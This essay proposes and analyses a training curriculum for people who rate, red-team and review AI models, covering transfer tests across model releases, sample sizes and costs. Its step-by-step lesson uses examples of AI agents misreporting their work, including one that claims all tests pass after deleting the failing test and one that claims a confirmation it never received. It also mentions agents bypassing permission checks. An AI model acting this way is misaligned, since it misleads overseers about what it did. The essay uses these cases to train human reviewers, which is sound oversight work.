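An employer can plant faulty logs to see whether its reviewers catch them today, but to see whether the training lasts, it has to test them on a model that didn't exist when they took the course. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with raters, red-teamers or safety reviewers. A two-part curriculum is therefore only a proposal. Researchers have mostly tested its components one at a time, and often in other kinds of work.

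### A stable core and a dated supplement

The core would take about 20 hours, spread over several weeks. Its lessons would stay the same across models, though the examples would change. The supplement would be a page or two about current models, take about an hour to learn, and expire when the model changes.

Raters, red-teamers and reviewers could share most of the core curriculum but would need different supplements. Raters might get a list of the kinds of claims the model often invents, red-teamers a list of the attacks that worked last month, and reviewers a list of the ways agents have recently bypassed permission checks.

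| Core item | Best evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Standards of harm and quality | Lessons in a shared standard made people better at judging staff | Good for a fixed task, untested on a new model |
| Checking claims and records | Students learned to look up what others say about a website, and fact-checkers improved with practice | Good for factual claims, weak for agents' logs |
| Probability | A one-hour course improved forecasts of new events in each of four years | Good, but the gains were small and in another field |
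| Awareness of one's own errors | Feedback helped people match their confidence to their accuracy, while lessons about bias often left accuracy unchanged | Moderate with feedback, weak without it |
| Practice with feedback | Several experiments, with mixed results | Moderate |

Two experiments on feedback seem to conflict. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Nobody told them what to look for. Participants who were told after each of the 17 pairs whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

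*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans received one of five short lessons on AI images, or no lesson. People who practised on ten images, and were told only whether each answer was right, then caught 60.0% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% for people who had no lesson. Written hints about common flaws raised the figure to 68.8%, and the same hints with example images raised it to 74.3%. An explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

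The Czech participants may have learned more because they had more practice and could compare two passages on similar topics. Whatever the reason, practice in the core should include an explanation of each answer. The graduate students who studied labelled examples of a model's reasoning without explanations also did no better than the others.

The hints also lost much of their effect within two weeks, even though the test used the same generators. People who had seen the illustrated hints were at first 13 points ahead of people with no lesson, but by then only 5 points ahead. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 764 people returned, too few to rule out a lasting benefit of that size. An employer should probably repeat the supplement every few weeks even if the model hasn't changed.

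The supplement also needs examples of good work. Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 people two training sessions in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*. The group that saw only fake faces in training recognised 59% of real faces in the first session and 54% in the second. The groups that also saw real faces dropped by only about one point. The difference may be due to chance, but including examples of good work takes little effort.

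### One lesson, step by step

Suppose the lesson is about models that claim to have checked something. It might take 40 minutes and go like this:

1. The trainee reads two faulty cases. In one, an older chatbot works out a train refund, adds "I have double-checked this calculation", and gets the sum wrong. In the other, a newer agent repairs a program and reports that all the tests pass, but its log shows that it deleted the test that was failing. Mixed in with these are two sound cases, in which a chatbot's sum is right and an agent's tests really do pass.
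2. For each case, she says whether the claim is true, false or impossible to settle from the evidence. She gives a probability and a one-sentence reason, and can't change them afterwards.
3. The trainer shows her the correct sum and the deleted test. If she was 90% sure that a false claim was true, the trainer asks what had convinced her.
4. She says what the two faulty cases have in common. Only then does the trainer give the principle, which is that a statement that someone has checked something is not evidence of the check. She should look for what they did and what they found.
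5. Later, among unrelated tasks, she gets a case from a third model. An agent books a hall and tells the user that it has "confirmed step-free access with the venue". The record shows that it sent an email and received only an automatic reply. Nobody tells her that this case belongs to the lesson.

The chatbot and the agent make the same kind of false claim in different words and settings, so comparing them should help the trainee, just as comparing two stories helped people with the tumour puzzle. The delay makes the last case a better test of whether she thinks of the principle without help.

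### A test on the next model

To test the whole course, an employer would finish writing it while model N is current, so that nobody could adapt it to the next model, N+1. It would assign people at random to the core, the supplement, both, or neither. When N+1 arrived, everyone would judge answers by both models to the same kinds of question, without feedback. The employer could then calculate:

gain on a model = accuracy of trained people − accuracy of untrained people

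share kept = gain on N+1 / gain on N

This invented example compares training in cues with training in a method of checking. Each cell gives the accuracy of trained people, then of untrained people.

| Training | Model N | Model N+1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | 75% against 60% | 62% against 58% | 4 of 15 points, or 27% |
| Method | 70% against 60% | 66% against 58% | 8 of 10 points, or 80% |

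The accuracy of people trained in the method fell 4 points, from 70% to 66%. Untrained people's accuracy also fell by 2 points because the new model's faults were harder to spot, so only 2 of the 4 points came from training that no longer helped. Without the untrained group, the employer might conclude that the trained people had lost 4 points of skill.

The share kept can mislead on its own. A course that adds one point on both models keeps 100% of its benefit but is hardly worth taking. So the employer should look first at how accurate people are on N+1, then use the share to understand why.

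Chen and colleagues came closest to this design. They trained people on faces from StyleGAN3, then tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2. Their averages imply that after one session people caught about 84% of the StyleGAN3 faces, up from 68%, and 59% of the StyleGAN2 faces, up from 36%. People improved more on StyleGAN2, by about 22.5 points compared with 16, so by the formula they kept about 140% of the gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill did not transfer well, because people still did worse on StyleGAN2, but people had also done worse on it before the session.

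That figure is poor evidence that training still helps with a new model. StyleGAN2 is the older generator, although the faces chosen from it had fewer obvious flaws. Every group had some training, so part of the improvement could have come from practice. People also mistook more real faces for fakes. Both generators are GANs, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that cues from GANs may not carry over to diffusion models, a much bigger change than switching from one GAN to another.

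The test should therefore include as many good answers as bad ones, and the employer should report mistakes on each separately. The employer can also use two sets of answers and swap their order for some raters, as the experiment with intelligence analysts did with images, so that nobody judges the same answer twice and differences in difficulty cancel out. Kamali and colleagues repeated their analysis without five images that had appeared in the lesson. An employer can avoid this overlap by keeping practice answers out of the test.

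### How many people would it take?

The number of judgments needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical accuracy and d is the smallest difference the employer wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If accuracy is near 60% and the difference is 5 points, each group needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or about 1,500 judgments.

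Small effects take far more judgments to detect. Rehman and colleagues found a difference of 2.8 percentage points at an accuracy of about 70%. To detect that reliably, they would have needed about 4,300 judgments in each group, but they had about 1,500.

The formula assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. In practice each person gives many, and a careful person's judgments tend to be right together. If each person gives m judgments, the employer has to multiply n by:

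1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The number ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than different people's to 1 if they are identical. The experiment by Geissler and colleagues gives a rough idea of its size. If everyone without a lesson had been equally good, their scores on ten fake images would have had a standard deviation of about 15 points. It was about 24, which implies a ρ of about 0.15. Detecting 5 points near 60% would then take:

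| Judgments per person | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 20 | 5,900 | 300 |
| 40 | 10,500 | 260 |

Going from 20 to 40 judgments each reduces the number of people needed per group by only about 40, and tired people may judge differently. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers of news articles became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments and less accurate after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". The evidence for the decline is weak, because 1,054 people gave only 2,318 judgments, so few can have reached 30. Still, judging 20 answers from each of two models would take 40 judgments, so it would be sensible to split them into two sittings and mix the models in each.

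Four groups of 300 would make 1,200 people, as many as Geissler and colleagues recruited. The employer could need fewer people if it also tested everyone before the course, because it could then adjust for each person's starting skill.

Even this would give only a rough estimate of the share kept. In the invented example, the true figure behind the method's 80% could be anywhere from about 35% to 125%. A single release is also only one example of how models change, and if N+1 happens to resemble N, cues will look more durable than they are. The employer should use many different answers and repeat the test over several releases, preferably including models from another developer.

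### Who decides what the right answers are?

The test needs an answer key, so the safest items contain planted faults or claims that people can settle by running a program or checking a record. The test also needs some natural faults, because planted ones may not resemble those a new model makes. Natural faults are easier to confirm in small parts of a response. Jain and colleagues had people verify single sentences partly because reliable answers for whole responses were harder to obtain.

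Experts may disagree because they use different standards. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases scored the same AI answers, each with their own list of criteria. On one case, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%, so an average would have been meaningless as an answer key. Experts should agree on the criteria before they score the answers, then discuss any large differences that remain.

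Raters sometimes disagree only about whether to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one.

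The researchers scored each AI judge against all five people rather than against their majority vote. If three people prefer answer A and two prefer B, a judge who picks A scores 60% and one who picks B scores 40%. Scoring against the majority would give them 100% and 0%, as if all five had agreed. An employer could score its raters the same way on matters of taste, provided it remembers that nobody can score 100% on a question that divides people. It should be more reluctant to drop a rater who disagrees with the rest, because that rater may be the only one who checked.

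When raters disagree about a question of fact, someone has to look at the evidence instead of counting votes, even if two pharmacists say a dose is safe and only one says it isn't. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the item can still test whether raters recognise that the answer is uncertain. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as models improve, because experts will find it harder to tell which of two ratings is right. The employer should therefore keep its planted faults secret and add to them while people can still design good ones.

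### Are tips cheap enough to keep replacing?

One objection to the core is that an employer could teach only current tips and replace them with every release. Suppose the core takes 400 hours to write and 20 hours for each person to learn. For each release, new tips take 80 hours to find and check and one hour for each person to learn. Suppose also that half the staff leave each year and are replaced.

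| Hours of work | 500 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Core, first year | 10,400 | 800 |
| Core, each later year | 5,000 | 200 |
| Tips, four releases a year | 2,320 | 400 |
| Tips, twelve releases a year | 6,960 | 1,200 |

With a large staff and a release every three months, teaching tips takes much less work than teaching the core. After its first year, the core takes less work if releases are monthly or the team is small, because a small team has fewer people to share the work of finding tips.

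Twenty hours may also be too few. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) reports 25 to 40 hours for a single stage of training for experts who maintain a terrorism database, and Cen and colleagues took one and a half to three months to train video annotators.

Tips may also bring larger gains. In the invented example, people trained in cues are 4 points ahead of untrained people on the new model until they get new tips. If the new tips are as good as the old ones were, they are then 15 points ahead. People trained in the method are 8 points ahead throughout. If w is the fraction of the model's life that passes before the new tips are ready, the average gain from tips is:

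4w + 15(1 − w)

This is more than 8 points if w is less than about 0.64, so tips would do better if the employer could find and teach them within about eight weeks of a quarterly release, or a little under three weeks of a monthly one.

The objection is therefore a good one, but someone has to find the new tips by checking a sample of the new model's answers without knowing its faults, a skill the core teaches. New tips may also help less than the old ones if the new model's mistakes leave few visible signs. A company with 500 raters might teach the full core to the 20 or so who audit new models and a shorter version to everyone else. It could use the transfer test to check whether the shorter version is enough.

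### Why not hire better judges?

An employer could instead select people who are already good at the job. The experiment on super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, lets us compare selection and training directly. Gray and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is zero if people can't tell AI faces from real ones and negative if they tend to mistake each kind for the other.

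| Sensitivity | No lesson | Five-minute lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Choosing super-recognisers improved sensitivity by 0.51, and giving ordinary viewers the very short lesson improved it by 0.42. Doing both, by giving super-recognisers the lesson, improved it by 1.23.

But super-recognisers are rare. They had to score at least two standard deviations above average on three tests of face recognition. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 44 would pass even one such test, so an employer that wanted 500 equally rare raters would have to screen at least 22,000 people.

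The employer would also need to know what to screen for. A candidate who judges today's answers well may do so because they know today's models well. The untrained group's results in the transfer test would show whether people who judge N well also judge N+1 well. If they do, the employer can use performance on N as a hiring test.

Training may add less for people with relevant experience. Among the intelligence analysts, those with no background in digital forensics gained about 9 points from the lesson, and those with more than a year of experience in it gained about 2. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference may be due to chance. Even excellent judges would have to learn what their employer counts as harm.

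### Would AI raters make the question moot?

The most serious objection is that AI systems will soon do the judging. The best models already beat young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits. An AI rater can also start using new tips immediately, while 500 people would each need an hour to learn them.

That result comes from portraits made with July 2025 versions of the generators, so it doesn't show how well the models would do on newer fakes. Kim and colleagues also found that the models had not overtaken young adults in calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy. Calibration matters if an employer accepts an AI rater's confident verdicts and sends the rest to people, as Jain and colleagues did, because an overconfident rater would fail to pass on some of the cases that people most need to see.

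AI raters may well take over most of the checking. Jain and colleagues point out that people would still have to write the rules for AI raters and evaluate their work. Probably fewer people would be needed, but they would be better trained and would work on cases that are difficult for the AI or depend on human values. These people would need the lessons on standards as much as raters do now, but perhaps fewer lessons on looking up facts.

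An employer can find out by adding an AI rater to the transfer test. It would compare three setups on answers from N+1: the AI rater alone, the AI rater assisted by trained people, and the AI rater assisted by untrained people. If trained people add nothing on factual questions, the employer can stop teaching them to check facts. It should repeat the comparison whenever the model or the AI rater changes, and include some faults the AI rater is known to miss.
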